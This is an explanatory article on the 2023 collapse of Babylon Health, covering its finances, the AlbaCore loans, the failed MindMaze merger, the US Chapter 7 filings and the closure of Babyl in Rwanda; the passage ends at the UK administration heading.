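# The 2023 collapse of Babylon Health: the failed MindMaze merger, the US bankruptcy and the UK administration

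## Babylon's business and finances before May 2023

Ali Parsa, a former Goldman Sachs banker who had founded the private hospital group Circle, started the digital healthcare company Babylon Health in London in 2013. Patients used its app to see doctors by video and to check their symptoms with a chatbot, which the company presented as artificial intelligence (AI). Babylon supplied GP at Hand, an NHS general practice in London, and from about 2020 it grew very fast in the United States by taking on the cost of patients' medical care. It ran out of money in 2023. A plan led by its main lender to take it private and merge it with the Swiss firm MindMaze failed on 7 August. Two US subsidiaries filed for liquidation on 9 August, and administrators sold the UK business to another health company, eMed, on 30 August.

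### What Babylon sold

Babylon's oldest line of business was clinical services. Customers paid for consultations with doctors and other clinicians by the appointment, by a set fee per patient, or by a mix of the two. In the UK the main customer was the NHS. GP at Hand opened in 2017 and had about 115,000 patients by October 2022, according to Sifted's *‘My biggest mistake was taking the company public’* (2022), an interview with Parsa. Babylon also had private UK patients and licensed its software to other organisations. Sifted's *The rise — and fall — of Babylon* (2023), an investigation that drew on nine former senior employees, names the insurers Bupa and Prudential, the technology companies Samsung and Tencent, and the governments of Rwanda and Saudi Arabia among its partners. The Prudential deal, signed in 2018 to bring the app to several Asian countries, was worth $100 million.

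By 2022, Babylon earned most of its revenue from US "value-based care" contracts. Their share of revenue rose from 32.9% in 2020 to 68.2% in 2021 and 92.5% in 2022, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of Babylon's annual report for 2022. Total revenue over those years grew from $79 million to $323 million to $1.11 billion. Revenue from value-based care therefore rose from roughly $26 million in 2020 to a little over $1 billion in 2022, while revenue from everything else, including the NHS work and the software, fell from about $103 million in 2021 to about $83 million in 2022.

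### The New York listing

Private investors funded Babylon's early growth. The company raised $60 million in 2017 and, by Sifted's count, $550 million in 2019. Parsa then turned to the stock market. In June 2021 the law firm Freshfields (2021) announced that it was advising him on a merger with Alkuri Global Acquisition Corp., a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC is a shell company that sells shares to the public, holds the cash, and looks for a private company to merge with. The private company gets a stock market listing and whatever cash is left in the shell. Parsa told Sifted that he chose this route because it let Babylon show investors its revenue forecasts, whereas an ordinary flotation would have relied on its historical figures, which were small.

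The merger closed in October 2021 at a valuation of $4.2 billion. Shares in Babylon Holdings Limited, the group's Jersey-registered parent company ("the parent"), began trading in New York.

Much of the expected cash never arrived. BNN Bloomberg (2023) explained that a SPAC's shareholders may ask for their money back once they learn which company it has chosen. Parsa said he found out about 24 hours before the listing that investors had done so on a "massive" scale. He went ahead anyway, with the company about $300 million short. A year later the share price had fallen 96% from its peak, and Babylon had cut about 100 jobs and given up all but one of its NHS contracts.

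### How value-based care works

In most healthcare, a provider earns more when it treats more. Under value-based care, a health plan pays the provider a fixed monthly sum per member, and the provider is responsible for the cost of the member's care, including care from other providers. Babylon said in its second-quarter 2022 results that under its value-based care contracts it took responsibility for all or part of any surplus or deficit against the fixed payment.

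Suppose a plan pays a provider $500 a month for each of 10,000 members, or $60 million a year. The provider pays hospitals, specialists and pharmacies $495 a month for the average member and spends another $50 on its own doctors, software and managers, so it loses $45 per member per month, or $5.4 million a year. If it grows to 40,000 members on the same terms, its revenue rises to $240 million and its loss to $21.6 million. Growth would reduce its own costs per member somewhat, since one software system can serve many members, but even if those costs fell from $50 to $10, it would still lose $5 per member per month.

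The provider in the example would make a small profit at its original size if its outside bills fell by 10%. Babylon told investors it could cut such bills because an app and quick access to a doctor would keep people out of hospital. Parsa pointed to a peer-reviewed 2021 paper that found 15 to 30% fewer short-term hospital visits among patients whose care Babylon managed. Sifted noted that every author either worked for Babylon or owned shares in it.

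### Results for 2022 and early 2023

Babylon's revenue was $1.11 billion in 2022, more than three times the 2021 figure. Press accounts of its 2022 net loss conflict. Medical Device Network gave $221.4 million, while a figure of $369 million also circulated. Accounting rules alone could change Babylon's reported losses substantially. The company originally announced a loss of $91.4 million for the first quarter of 2022, in a release carried by Business Wire, but later reported a loss of $29.1 million for the same quarter under US accounting rules.

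That revision matters for reading the last full set of quarterly results before the rescue attempts, which Babylon (2023) published on 10 May 2023:

| $ million | January–March 2022 | January–March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 266.4 | 311.1 |
| Value-based care revenue | 246.6 | 287.5 |
| Claims (cost of members' outside care) | 247.6 | 283.9 |
| Loss from operations | 101.7 | 54.4 |
| Gain from revaluation | 78.8 | 0.3 |
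| Net loss | 29.1 | 63.2 |

Babylon's loss from operations almost halved from a year before. Its net loss more than doubled, and several accounts of the collapse cite this as evidence that the business was getting worse. However, a one-off paper gain of $78.8 million, mostly connected with the stock market listing, had reduced the 2022 net loss. The loss from operations excludes that gain.

On 9 March 2023, Babylon forecast that it would be profitable by mid-2024 on "adjusted EBITDA", a measure of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation that also leaves out share-based pay, restructuring costs and several other items. Its loss on this measure was $45.8 million in the first quarter of 2023, down from $82.6 million. Even if the forecast had come true, Babylon would still have had to cover its interest, which came to $8.8 million in that quarter.

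Babylon's more immediate problem was cash, which fell from $262.6 million at the start of 2022 to $77.7 million at the end of March 2023. Of that, $52.1 million was held by Meritage, a Californian doctors' network that Babylon was trying to sell. Operations had used $38.4 million in the previous three months, a rate at which the $25.6 million outside Meritage would last about two months. Babylon also had $295.4 million in loans and borrowings, more than the $208.0 million at which it valued its total assets.

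Babylon's main lender was AlbaCore Capital, a London credit investor, whose loans were secured. A secured lender has a legal claim over particular assets of the borrower, such as shares in its subsidiaries, and can take or sell them if the borrower defaults. Ordinary creditors share what remains, and shareholders are paid last. A British company that cannot pay its debts may enter administration, in which insolvency practitioners take control from the directors and run, rescue or sell the company while a legal freeze stops creditors from collecting their debts. Under Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code, the business closes, and a trustee sells the company's assets and distributes the proceeds to creditors. In the risk warnings attached to its May 2023 results, Babylon listed administration for the parent company and US bankruptcy among its possible courses of action.

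### Why the money ran out

Babylon's US contracts left it little money to cover its other costs. In the first quarter of 2023, claims took up 98.8% of its $287.5 million in value-based care revenue, leaving $3.6 million. Sales, general and administrative costs alone were $48.4 million that quarter. Babylon also held a reserve of $13.1 million for contracts on which it expected costs to exceed payments, up from $6.1 million three months earlier.

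Former employees told Sifted that some of these costs arose in Missouri, where Babylon took on patients in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and assumed its London app would work for them. Many patients had no smartphone, or had one too basic to run the app. The company built a web version and sent staff door to door to sign people up, at an extra cost that one former employee put at $3 million to $5 million. More broadly, according to an article from INFORMS (2023), a professional society for operations research, Medicaid members often have undetected mental illness, addiction or unstable housing, and Babylon's cost models "most likely" failed to allow for this, though that is an outsider's informed guess, made without seeing the models.

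The contracts were improving, though. A year earlier, claims had equaled 100.4% of value-based care revenue. Babylon had since dropped two Medicaid contracts and started a commercial plan under Ambetter, a brand of the insurer Centene, whose contracts it later lost. Nearly 60% of its value-based care revenue now came from outside Medicaid. The US business still had very thin margins, and these figures do not show whether it would have become profitable with more time.

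The NHS work had a similar weakness on a much smaller scale. A former employee told Sifted that the NHS paid Babylon about £100 per patient per year. Critics accused Babylon of picking healthy patients. GP at Hand's patients were mostly young, but they asked for six consultations a year on average, according to *Weighed in the Balances* in the London Review of Books. If both figures are right, Babylon received less than £17 per consultation. Parsa said in 2022 that the company lost money on every UK patient.

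Some former staff blamed the technology. Hugh Harvey, who worked on the regulation of Babylon's clinical AI in 2016 and 2017, told Sifted that when he joined, the chatbot ran on an Excel spreadsheet of clinical pathways written by junior doctors. In 2017 the company began building a probabilistic model to infer a diagnosis from symptoms and risk factors, but doctors still entered the probabilities by hand. Harvey was willing to count only the initial language processing as AI, which recognised that a user who typed "headache" was describing their head. Later versions were better, but other employees said that separate teams had built tools that did not share information. If a patient told the symptom checker that they smoked, the tool that estimated their risk of disease would not receive the answer.

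Babylon's value-based care contracts only made financial sense if it could deliver care for less than the health plans expected. Harvey thinks the promise of AI brought in the investment and the deals, and that the technology then failed to do what the company had promised. But his first-hand knowledge ends in 2017, before the big US contracts, and nobody has published an estimate of how much a better symptom checker would have saved. Hospital treatment for people who are already seriously ill is expensive however well an app sorts their symptoms. Babylon was also spending little on improvement by early 2023, when research and development costs were $4.5 million in the first quarter, down from $17.3 million a year earlier.

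Academic writers have tended to focus on Babylon's funding. *Venture capital, the fetish of artificial intelligence, and the contradictions of making intangible assets*, a Marxist case study in the journal *Economy and Society* based on 81 interviews with investors, doctors, officials and others, argues that investors price shares in a loss-making start-up by the profits they expect one day. The company has to sustain that expectation to raise its next round. In this account, Babylon did so for years with the idea of an intelligent "doctor in your pocket", but when profits failed to appear, nothing else supported its valuation. Powell (2026), in *Deceptive Stories About Scale*, describes the same pattern in the NHS, where Babylon promised that software would make care more efficient as patient numbers grew.

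There is good evidence for this reading from inside the company. After the 2019 funding round, Parsa gave senior managers copies of *Blitzscaling*, a book on growing companies at extreme speed, and the number of staff rose from 705 at the end of 2018 to about 1,700 in mid-2022. One former leader recalled Parsa saying that Babylon could not concentrate on a single medical condition because that would break its promises to investors. Rising interest rates then made it harder to raise money. In the seven months to October 2022, only one digital health start-up in the world, the French insurer Alan, raised more than $200 million, about the sum Babylon still needed. Dependence on investors explains when Babylon collapsed, but the reason it needed so much of their money lies in its contracts.

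Parsa called the listing his "biggest mistake" at Babylon, though he added that he would have made the same decision again with what he knew at the time. In early 2023, Hagen asked him about the falling share price in *Q&A*, an interview for the trade site MobiHealthNews. Parsa replied that the SPAC had been costly and had left a New York-listed company with almost no American shareholders to support its stock. He also said investors had switched overnight from wanting growth to wanting profit, while staff, managers and clients needed far longer to change. By then, he said, Babylon had cut about $125 million of costs, and the sale of Meritage would leave it fully financed. He did not respond to Sifted's questions after the collapse, but he later gave his account in The Healthtech Podcast's *Ali Parsa* (2025).

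His account is self-serving in places, but the figures give it some support. The $300 million shortfall in 2021 is almost exactly what Babylon owed by March 2023. Babylon expected to reach adjusted profitability in the middle of 2024, five quarters later, and at the rate it was using cash in early 2023 it would have needed about $190 million to get there. With the missing money it could probably have done so, provided the forecast was sound. The hope he placed in Meritage looks weaker, because the assets Babylon was holding for sale exceeded the liabilities attached to them by only $38 million on its books, and it had not completed the sale by the end of March 2023. Nobody can now test the forecast, which Babylon withdrew on 10 May 2023, the day it announced an interim loan from AlbaCore and a proposal to take the company private.

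## The plan to go private and merge with MindMaze, May to August 2023

### AlbaCore's loans

AlbaCore began lending to Babylon when the company listed in New York. In October 2021 AlbaCore's law firm, Shearman & Sterling (2021), announced an investment of up to $200 million. Babylon could decide how much to take once the SPAC merger closed. The interest rate depended partly on whether Babylon delivered affordable care in under-served areas. AlbaCore also received warrants to buy 0.5% of Babylon's shares at a token price. Together with the money from the SPAC merger, the loan was supposed to give Babylon access to up to $775 million.

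Babylon borrowed the full $200 million on 4 November 2021 and another $100 million on 31 March 2022, through notes due in 2026 that were unsecured at first. Babylon's *Form 8-K* (2023) of 10 May, a type of report US-listed companies use to disclose major events, gives the terms of this debt and of most of the lending that followed.

By March 2023 Babylon needed more money quickly. AlbaCore's funds provided it through "bridge notes", short-term loans that keep a company running until it can complete a larger deal. The funds agreed to a second set of notes in May and a third in July. Babylon's *Form 8-K* (2023) of 17 July describes the third set.

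| Bridge notes agreed in 2023 | Cash to Babylon ($ million) | Debt created ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 30.0 | 34.5 |
| 10 May | 30.0 | 34.5 |
| 17 July | up to 10.0 | up to 11.5 |
| Total | up to 70.0 | up to 80.5 |

AlbaCore bought the notes at a discount, so Babylon had to repay $1.15, before interest, for every $1 of cash it received. Babylon received $6 million of the July money on 20 July and expected the other $4 million a week later, but that payment needed AlbaCore's approval. Babylon did not say in its later announcement how much it had drawn, so the cash total may be slightly below $70 million.

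The interest rate was Term SOFR, a US benchmark that stood at about 5% in mid-2023, plus 12 percentage points and a small adjustment. The interest was added to the principal each month rather than paid in cash. On those terms, $10 million of cash received in May 2023 would have become a debt of about $13.6 million a year later. AlbaCore was also entitled to a 15% fee, calculated after deducting the discount and some costs, which fell due if Babylon repaid early or any company in the group became insolvent.

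In connection with the March loan, AlbaCore's funds bought 534,911 Babylon shares, 2.3% of the total, at their nominal value of about $565 altogether. The terms were harsh, but AlbaCore was taking a large risk, because Babylon was still losing money and had little cash left outside the Meritage doctors' network.

### How AlbaCore gained control

The bridge notes were secured from the start. By 10 May, companies in the Babylon group had also granted security for the original $300 million, so AlbaCore now ranked ahead of suppliers and other ordinary creditors for the old debt as well as the new. This additional security appears to have been one of the conditions of the March loan, which provided $30 million of new cash, though Babylon's account of the terms does not describe the negotiations.

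AlbaCore also gained influence over the board. On 17 April Babylon needed a waiver to draw the last part of the March loan. In exchange, among other things, it gave the bridge noteholders the right to nominate an independent director. Once that director had joined, the board could have no more than five members, including two noteholder nominees. Babylon also agreed to give the noteholders more information about its finances and operations. The May agreement tightened the limits on how the group managed its cash and on loans between its companies.

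The most powerful term made the bridge notes "repayable on demand". A borrower with an ordinary term loan can usually keep the money until an agreed date if it meets the loan's conditions. Under the bridge notes, a trustee acting for the noteholders could demand repayment with five business days' notice, whether or not Babylon had met its conditions. The May agreement set 16 June as the earliest repayment date, but the July agreement set no earliest date for the notes.

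Babylon had no realistic way to meet such a demand, and if it failed to pay, AlbaCore could enforce its security. The agreements called the delivery of a repayment notice the "Trigger Event", which would start the plan to take Babylon private. AlbaCore could therefore largely decide when the restructuring would start.

### The agreement of 10 May

Babylon and AlbaCore signed a "framework implementation agreement" on the same day as the second bridge loan. It set out how Babylon's businesses would pass to private owners after a repayment notice:

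1. The parent would transfer assets, and its investments in subsidiaries, to Babylon Group Holdings Limited ("Babylon Group Holdings"), the English company directly below it.
2. The parent's board would ask the High Court in London to appoint administrators to the parent, but to no other company in the group.
3. The administrators would sell Babylon Group Holdings, along with certain other assets, to a new company funded by AlbaCore and possibly other investors.
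4. The parent would then dissolve, as would any subsidiaries that the new company had not taken.

This arrangement was meant to keep the insolvency away from the businesses that treated patients. Commercial contracts often let a customer leave when a supplier becomes insolvent. The companies below the parent would have a new owner but would not enter administration themselves, so they could keep their staff and possibly their customers. The parent had borrowed the March money, but Babylon Group Holdings issued the May and July bridge notes, so AlbaCore was now lending directly to the part of the group that it expected to survive.

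The new owners would provide further funding, and AlbaCore would give the business longer to repay its existing debt. The agreement also included a new long-term incentive plan for employees. Babylon (2023) said in its press release that the board had approved the proposal after considering other options, including additional financing and the sale of Meritage.

Another buyer could still come forward before the plan took effect, which Babylon expected between 16 and 30 June. But a rival offer had to repay all of the group's existing debt and give the business enough cash to operate, and AlbaCore had sole discretion to decide whether it did. With the May notes fully drawn, Babylon would owe AlbaCore $369 million before interest and fees, against total assets of $208.0 million on its books. It is not surprising that no such bid emerged, since a bidder would have had to believe that Babylon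 was worth far more than the book value of its assets. Telecare Aware, a trade news site, noted in *Babylon Health to go private with AlbaCore in planned ‘Take Private Proposal’* that Babylon disclosed no competing proposals between 10 May and 23 June.

### Why shareholders had no vote and no payment

Under AlbaCore's plan, the buyer would acquire the parent's main asset, Babylon Group Holdings, from the administrators, who can sell a company's assets without asking its shareholders. In an ordinary takeover, the buyer acquires the company's shares, and shareholders vote on the deal or decide individually whether to sell. Babylon's shareholders would keep their shares in the parent, but the parent would have almost nothing left and would soon cease to exist. Babylon said shareholders would not vote because AlbaCore would be exercising rights under its debt agreements and court-appointed administrators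 would carry out the sale.

Shareholders received no payment because Babylon owed AlbaCore alone far more than the book value of its assets, and shareholders are paid last in an insolvency.

Babylon's share price fell by more than a third on the day after the announcement, from $2.05 to around $1.28, according to Healthcare Dive. The company had cancelled its conference call to discuss first-quarter results, according to its release on Business Wire.

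The largest losses fell on a small group of institutions. UKTN's *Ex-unicorn Babylon to delist from New York, wipes out shareholders* (2023) reported that the Swedish investment companies Kinnevik and VNV Global, the pension fund AMF and the fund manager Swedbank Robur together held 42% of Babylon, and that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund held another 12%. Most of their money had already gone by then, as the share price had dropped from a high of $272.50 to $0.77. The high is adjusted for Babylon's merger of every 25 shares into one in December 2022, and the highest price anyone paid at the time was about $10.90. AlbaCore's 2.3% holding implies that there were roughly 23 million shares, which at $0.77 made the whole company worth about $18 million. Even if the plan had paid shareholders the full market price, they would have recovered less than 1% of the $4.2 billion at which Babylon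 had listed.

### MindMaze replaces the new company

On 23 June Babylon announced that it would go ahead with AlbaCore's proposal, but that its core operating subsidiaries would now go to MindMaze Group SA, a Swiss company that made rehabilitation products for people with neurological conditions. Healthcare Dive described the products as therapy and monitoring tools that resembled video games. MindMaze had announced fundraisings of $125 million in October 2021 and $105 million in early 2022.

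AlbaCore was Babylon's main lender and also an investor in MindMaze. It might have hoped that a combined company would be worth more than two separate ones, or that MindMaze's money would help repay Babylon's debt, but neither motive is documented. Because AlbaCore had sole discretion over rival offers, its investment in MindMaze gave shareholders reason to be uneasy. Given the size of the debt, though, this conflict of interest probably made no difference to what they received.

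The companies said the merger would create "a powerful digital-first global AI-driven healthcare business" focused on preventing illness. The practical connection between the two businesses is less clear. Babylon earned most of its revenue from value-based care in the US, while MindMaze sold specialised treatment for problems such as the after-effects of stroke. Some of Babylon's patients might have used MindMaze's products, but that would have changed the economics of Babylon's contracts very little.

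The deal was supposed to reduce Babylon's debt and pay for its operations. MindMaze would put cash into the business, according to UKTN, and pay off some of the debt, according to Sifted, but neither publication gave an amount. Babylon expected to complete the deal in July.

That timetable depended on work the companies had not finished. On 28 June Babylon (2023) said that completion was subject to agreed documents, various conditions and any required approvals. More than three weeks later, in the report on its July loan, Babylon still listed the risk that it might not reach definitive agreements with AlbaCore and MindMaze. Babylon apparently had no final contract obliging MindMaze to take over the business, although some press reports described the June announcement as an agreed merger.

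The July loan was also small compared with Babylon's needs. At the rate its operations used cash in the first quarter, $10 million would have lasted about three and a half weeks, until roughly mid-August.

### Leaving the New York Stock Exchange

Babylon left the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) while it was pursuing the MindMaze deal, but for a separate legal reason. On 22 June, the day before the MindMaze announcement, the exchange notified Babylon that it had broken two listing rules. Its market value had averaged less than $50 million over 30 trading days while its shareholders' equity was also below $50 million, and its closing share price had averaged less than $1 over the same period. Babylon had consolidated its shares the previous December to try to avoid the same price problem.

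Companies can usually try to fix such breaches. Babylon could have submitted a plan to meet the market value standard again within 18 months, and had six months to raise its share price (NYSE, 2023). It told the exchange on 28 June that it would do neither, because it expected to complete the MindMaze deal in July. The NYSE suspended trading the next day and began delisting proceedings. From 30 June the shares traded on OTC Pink, a lightly regulated market for shares without an exchange listing. Babylon expected the formal delisting to take effect on 28 July.

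By the time the merger failed, Babylon had already given up its listing. This probably made little difference, because a company with a market value of about $18 million could hardly have raised the money it needed by selling new shares, especially after telling investors they would receive nothing.

### The failure of the deal

On 7 August Babylon announced that the transaction "will not proceed". Babylon's *Form 8-K* (2023) of that date gave no reason and did not identify who had withdrawn. The filing reported that Babylon had no binding commitment for further financing and was seeking a buyer for its UK business, exiting its core US business and still trying to sell Meritage. If it could not find funding and buyers, the companies concerned would enter bankruptcy, administration or another form of liquidation. Any sale would be subject to AlbaCore's rights, and Babylon did not expect the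 combined proceeds to exceed its debt to AlbaCore, so shareholders would again receive nothing.

Journalists could not establish much more at the time. Babylon did not immediately respond to questions for MobiHealthNews' *Babylon pursues 'new strategic alternatives' as MindMaze deal canceled*, and Telecare Aware's *Babylon merger with AlbaCore and MindMaze collapses* noted that the announcement gave no explanation. In a comment below the Telecare Aware article, Donna Cusano argued that the two companies had never been a good fit, except in the minds of AlbaCore's staff. This is a reasonable but outside opinion of their businesses. The poor fit was just as visible in June, so it does not explain what changed in the following six weeks.

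Another possibility, which MindMaze's later history gives some support, is that it could not afford the deal. MindMaze avoided bankruptcy in mid-May 2025 by transferring part of its activities and most of its roughly 60 employees to a company called NeuroX, according to BioAlps' *Relief Therapeutics is preparing a reverse merger with NeuroX* (2025). NeuroX then merged with Relief Therapeutics, a listed Swiss drug company, in a deal completed in December 2025, and the merged company is now called MindMaze Therapeutics (MindMaze Therapeutics, 2025). The initial terms had valued NeuroX at CHF 1 billion, but by 4 September 2026 the whole merged company had a market value of about CHF 30 million. Its 2025 revenue was only CHF 0.6 million. Both figures come from Prakash's *MindMaze Therapeutics* (2026), research that the company paid for. In November 2026 the company announced that strategic investors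 had committed up to CHF 4 million in further financing (MindMaze Therapeutics, *MindMaze Therapeutics gibt Finanzierung in Höhe von 4 Millionen CHF bekannt*, 2026).

These difficulties became critical almost two years after the Babylon deal failed, so they are weak evidence of how much cash MindMaze had in August 2023. It had raised $230 million not long before, though it may have spent much of that. Babylon would have been an expensive acquisition even for a financially stronger company, since it was still losing money and owed about $380 million before interest and fees.

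If it was MindMaze that withdrew, that would also explain only part of what happened, because the original plan of 10 May had not required MindMaze. AlbaCore could in principle have returned to that plan and funded a new company itself, perhaps with other investors, but it made no binding commitment to do so. It may have concluded that further lending would only add to its losses, or it may have looked for partners and found none; the published documents do not establish which. They show that Babylon's survival had depended since March on AlbaCore's willingness to keep lending, and that by 7 August Babylon could no longer count on it.

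## The US closure and Chapter 7 filings, August 2023

### Centene ends its contracts

Centene, the insurer that accounted for nearly half of Babylon's US business, began to leave before the MindMaze deal failed. On Friday 4 August it told Babylon that Centene's health plans would not renew their contracts. On Monday 7 August Babylon announced that the merger was off and that it was leaving its core US business. The next day Centene ended all its contracts with Babylon immediately, except three with Meritage, the Californian doctors' network. On Wednesday 9 August two Babylon companies filed for liquidation in Delaware.

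Centene's contracts made up more than 48% of Babylon's US business in 2022, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy, winding down Babyl Rwanda*, which cites Babylon's 8 August securities filing. That was roughly $500 million of revenue. Immediate termination cut off payments that would have continued until each contract's end date if the contracts had simply not been renewed.

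Centene's notice of 4 August may help explain why the merger failed, because it is the clearest known change in Babylon's business between the June announcement and 7 August. Babylon gave no reason for the failure, so this connection is a guess. Babylon's value-based care contracts earned very little after claims, so losing some of them would not have increased its losses much at first. But a buyer had to believe the contracts would become profitable with time, and Centene was now cutting that time short. Keeping the operating companies out of insolvency, as the May plan intended, had not been enough to keep Centene as a customer.

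### The two petitions

Babylon Inc. and Babylon Healthcare Inc. were the two companies that filed. Babylon Healthcare Inc. is separate from Babylon Healthcare Services Limited, the English company that provided clinical services in the UK. Both US companies used the United States Bankruptcy Court's *Voluntary Petition for Non-Individuals Filing for Bankruptcy* (2023), a standard form on which a company estimates its finances by ticking broad ranges. According to ownership statements attached to their petitions, Babylon Group Holdings owned all of Babylon Inc., which owned all of Babylon Healthcare Inc.

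Paul-Henri Ferrand, Babylon's chief operating officer, was the only director of both companies. On 7 August he signed resolutions stating that neither had enough capital to keep operating, and that each should dismiss all its employees and file under Chapter 7. The electronic record of the Babylon Inc. resolution is timestamped 5:04 a.m. California time. Telecare Aware calls Centene's notice of 4 August the "precipitating act" of the bankruptcy, and it may well have contributed. The terminations of 8 August cannot have prompted the decision, because Ferrand had already made it.

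Each company estimated its liabilities at between $100 million and $500 million, according to Healthcare Dive (2023). Telecare Aware, citing Forbes, gives the same range for assets. Both listed hundreds of creditors, as Becker's Hospital Review noted in *Babylon Health files for bankruptcy*. Adding the two sets of liabilities together could count the same debt twice, since companies in the same group often guarantee the same loans. Both companies expected to have nothing left for unsecured creditors after paying the costs of the case.

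Digital Health's *Babylon files for liquidation in US Bankruptcy Court* (2023) reported that Babylon had at least three other subsidiaries incorporated in Delaware. Telecare Aware reported that none of them had filed. The two companies in Chapter 7 had until 24 August to give the court detailed lists of their assets and creditors, and the creditors were due to meet on 12 September.

### Why the companies did not reorganise

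The main alternative was Chapter 11, under which a company keeps operating, and must keep paying staff and suppliers, while it agrees a plan to reorganise its debts. Babylon had no binding commitment for further financing, and by the time its US companies filed, they had lost their main customer and decided to dismiss their employees. A new lender would normally have wanted to rank ahead of AlbaCore, which would have required AlbaCore's consent or a court ruling that its collateral remained adequately protected. Ferrand's resolutions mention "restructuring and strategic alternatives" but do not explain why he rejected them.

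The companies had more than $100 million of assets but expected to pay unsecured creditors nothing, probably because AlbaCore held security over those assets. Babylon owed AlbaCore far more than the book value of the whole group's assets, and that value was based on the business continuing to operate. Software, unfinished contracts and money owed by other Babylon companies would fetch much less in a liquidation.

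Suppliers, landlords and any hospitals with unpaid bills therefore had little chance of recovering their money. US bankruptcy law ranks unpaid wages, up to a cap, ahead of most other unsecured debts but behind a secured lender's claim on its collateral. AlbaCore was in a better position than the other creditors, but it also faced a large loss.

### US staff and patients

Babylon closed its US headquarters in Austin, Texas, on 7 August and laid off 94 people there, including Ferrand, according to its notice to the state. The total number of US job losses is unclear. In an email to employees that day, signed "Babylon Leadership" and obtained by Forbes, the company said that most US layoffs would take effect immediately and that it would keep most of its UK staff. It said employees in Rwanda and India would hear more in team meetings, and it warned staff not to talk to the press.

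Patients in the US lost access to Babylon's doctors and app, and their health plans had to find them other providers. They kept their health insurance, which came from those plans and not from Babylon. In their reports on the bankruptcy, neither Healthcare Dive nor Telecare Aware said how many people had to move or who took them on, so it is hard to judge how much the closure disrupted their care. The risk was probably greatest for people in the middle of treatment, since Centene had ended its contracts without a transition period.

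### Babyl in Rwanda

Babylon's Rwandan business, Babyl, had far more registered users than its UK practice. It began work in 2016 and signed a ten-year partnership with the government in March 2020, according to allAfrica. *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa* describes how patients booked appointments by dialling a code on a mobile phone, spoke to a nurse or doctor, and received a text message with a code to collect their medicine. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation had supported the service with $2.2 million.

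Babyl reported 2.8 million users at the end of 2022, about a fifth of Rwanda's population, and 4,000 consultations a day. The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023) gave a lower count of 2.4 to 2.5 million users, with more than 3.5 million consultations since launch, or about one and a half per user. In August 2020, when Babyl had 2 million registered patients, only about half had sought care through it, according to Furere, Absolomon and colleagues in *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026). The 2.8 million figure is therefore best read as the number of people who had signed up.

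Babyl's care in Rwanda seems to have been good. *The Medium Matters*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, compared phone and clinic care there by sending people trained to act as patients to 2,532 appointments. Phone care was better for respiratory infections and equally good for malaria. ICTworks, a website on technology in international development, identifies the phone service as Babyl and reports that its clinicians asked 60% to 100% more questions in 30% shorter consultations. The study covered only two common conditions, and Babyl did not treat children or manage chronic diseases such as diabetes.

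Babylon told its roughly 650 Rwandan employees on 7 August that it would begin winding Babyl down while looking for a new owner. The same day, the health minister, Sabin Nsanzimana, met Babyl's managing director, Shivon Byamukama, to draw up a contingency plan. Two weeks later Byamukama told The EastAfrican that the service was still open six days a week and that she was talking to investors. No rescue came in time, and a former employee told allAfrica that Babyl stopped operating around 7 September. The health ministry said it was still in talks with the company and advised people to go to their nearest health facility.

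Accounts differ on why Babyl closed, but the timing points to Babylon's collapse as the immediate cause. Furere and colleagues write that Babyl halted in September 2023 because the system "is being redesigned", and attribute its end partly to problems in how it worked with the health system. For example, clinic staff could not see the records of Babyl's consultations, and 41.7% of the health centres studied had no Babyl agent to help patients use the service. These problems may have made Babyl less attractive to a new owner. But the researchers collected their data between October 2022 and January 2023, before anyone knew the service would close, so their interviews cannot show why it did.

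No single service has clearly replaced Babyl. The government's main digital project, e-Ubuzima (also written e-Buzima), replaces paper medical records and lets health facilities share them. This addresses one of Babyl's weaknesses, but the system does not provide doctors. By July 2026 it was in about 70% of Rwanda's roughly 500 health centres, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *How Rwanda is delivering better health outcomes with digital tools* (2026).

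There is some evidence that remote consultations have returned. Yvan Butera, the minister of state for health, says in The New Times' *Rwanda launches AI-powered mobile apps to improve health services* that people can now contact a doctor by phone through a government platform. In a Rwandan university magazine, Mulisa, Mutabazi and colleagues describe a patient who consults his doctor this way and present e-Ubuzima as Babyl's successor. Neither article gives the number of users, so it is unclear whether the service comes close to Babyl's 4,000 consultations a day.

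### Meritage, the parent and later claims

Meritage was one of the few US assets Babylon could still hope to sell. It kept three Centene contracts when Babylon's other companies lost theirs, and in March it had held most of the group's cash. But a sale could not have changed the outcome for most creditors. The assets Babylon was holding for sale exceeded their liabilities by $38 million, and if the sale had raised that much, it would have covered about a tenth of the debt to AlbaCore. It is unclear whether Meritage was sold, to whom, or what AlbaCore received.

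The parent outlasted its US subsidiaries by several months and never entered the London administration planned in May. On 9 February 2024, a Jersey court appointed two liquidators from the accountancy firm Grant Thornton under Article 155 of Jersey's companies law, which allows the court to wind up a company when it considers this just and equitable. The liquidators' notice, Roberts and Pirie (2024), *Babylon Holdings Limited in liquidation*, gave creditors until 9 April to submit claims and set the same deadline for anyone who owed the company money. The liquidators probably had little to distribute, because the parent's main asset had been Babylon Group Holdings, which was itself in administration by then.

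The petitions' forecast that unsecured creditors would receive nothing was only an estimate. A Chapter 7 trustee can sometimes recover money by challenging payments or security that a company gave to existing creditors shortly before it filed. This power covers the 90 days before filing for most creditors, and the year before filing for insiders, such as those who control the company. AlbaCore had obtained security for its original $300 million loan by 10 May, 91 days before the petitions. If the two US companies had granted part of that security, a trustee would probably have needed to show that AlbaCore was an insider, perhaps because of its right to nominate directors, or to find another legal ground for challenging it. There is no sign that the timing was deliberate, and Babylon was already running out of cash.

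The press does not appear to have reported a lawsuit by the trustee or any payment to unsecured creditors. That is weak evidence that neither happened, because journalists rarely follow a liquidation to its end and the court's records may contain more. It is also unclear whether Babylon's shareholders sued over their losses, or what the Jersey liquidators recovered.

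## The UK administration, the sale to eMed and the effect on NHS patients

### The search for a buyer

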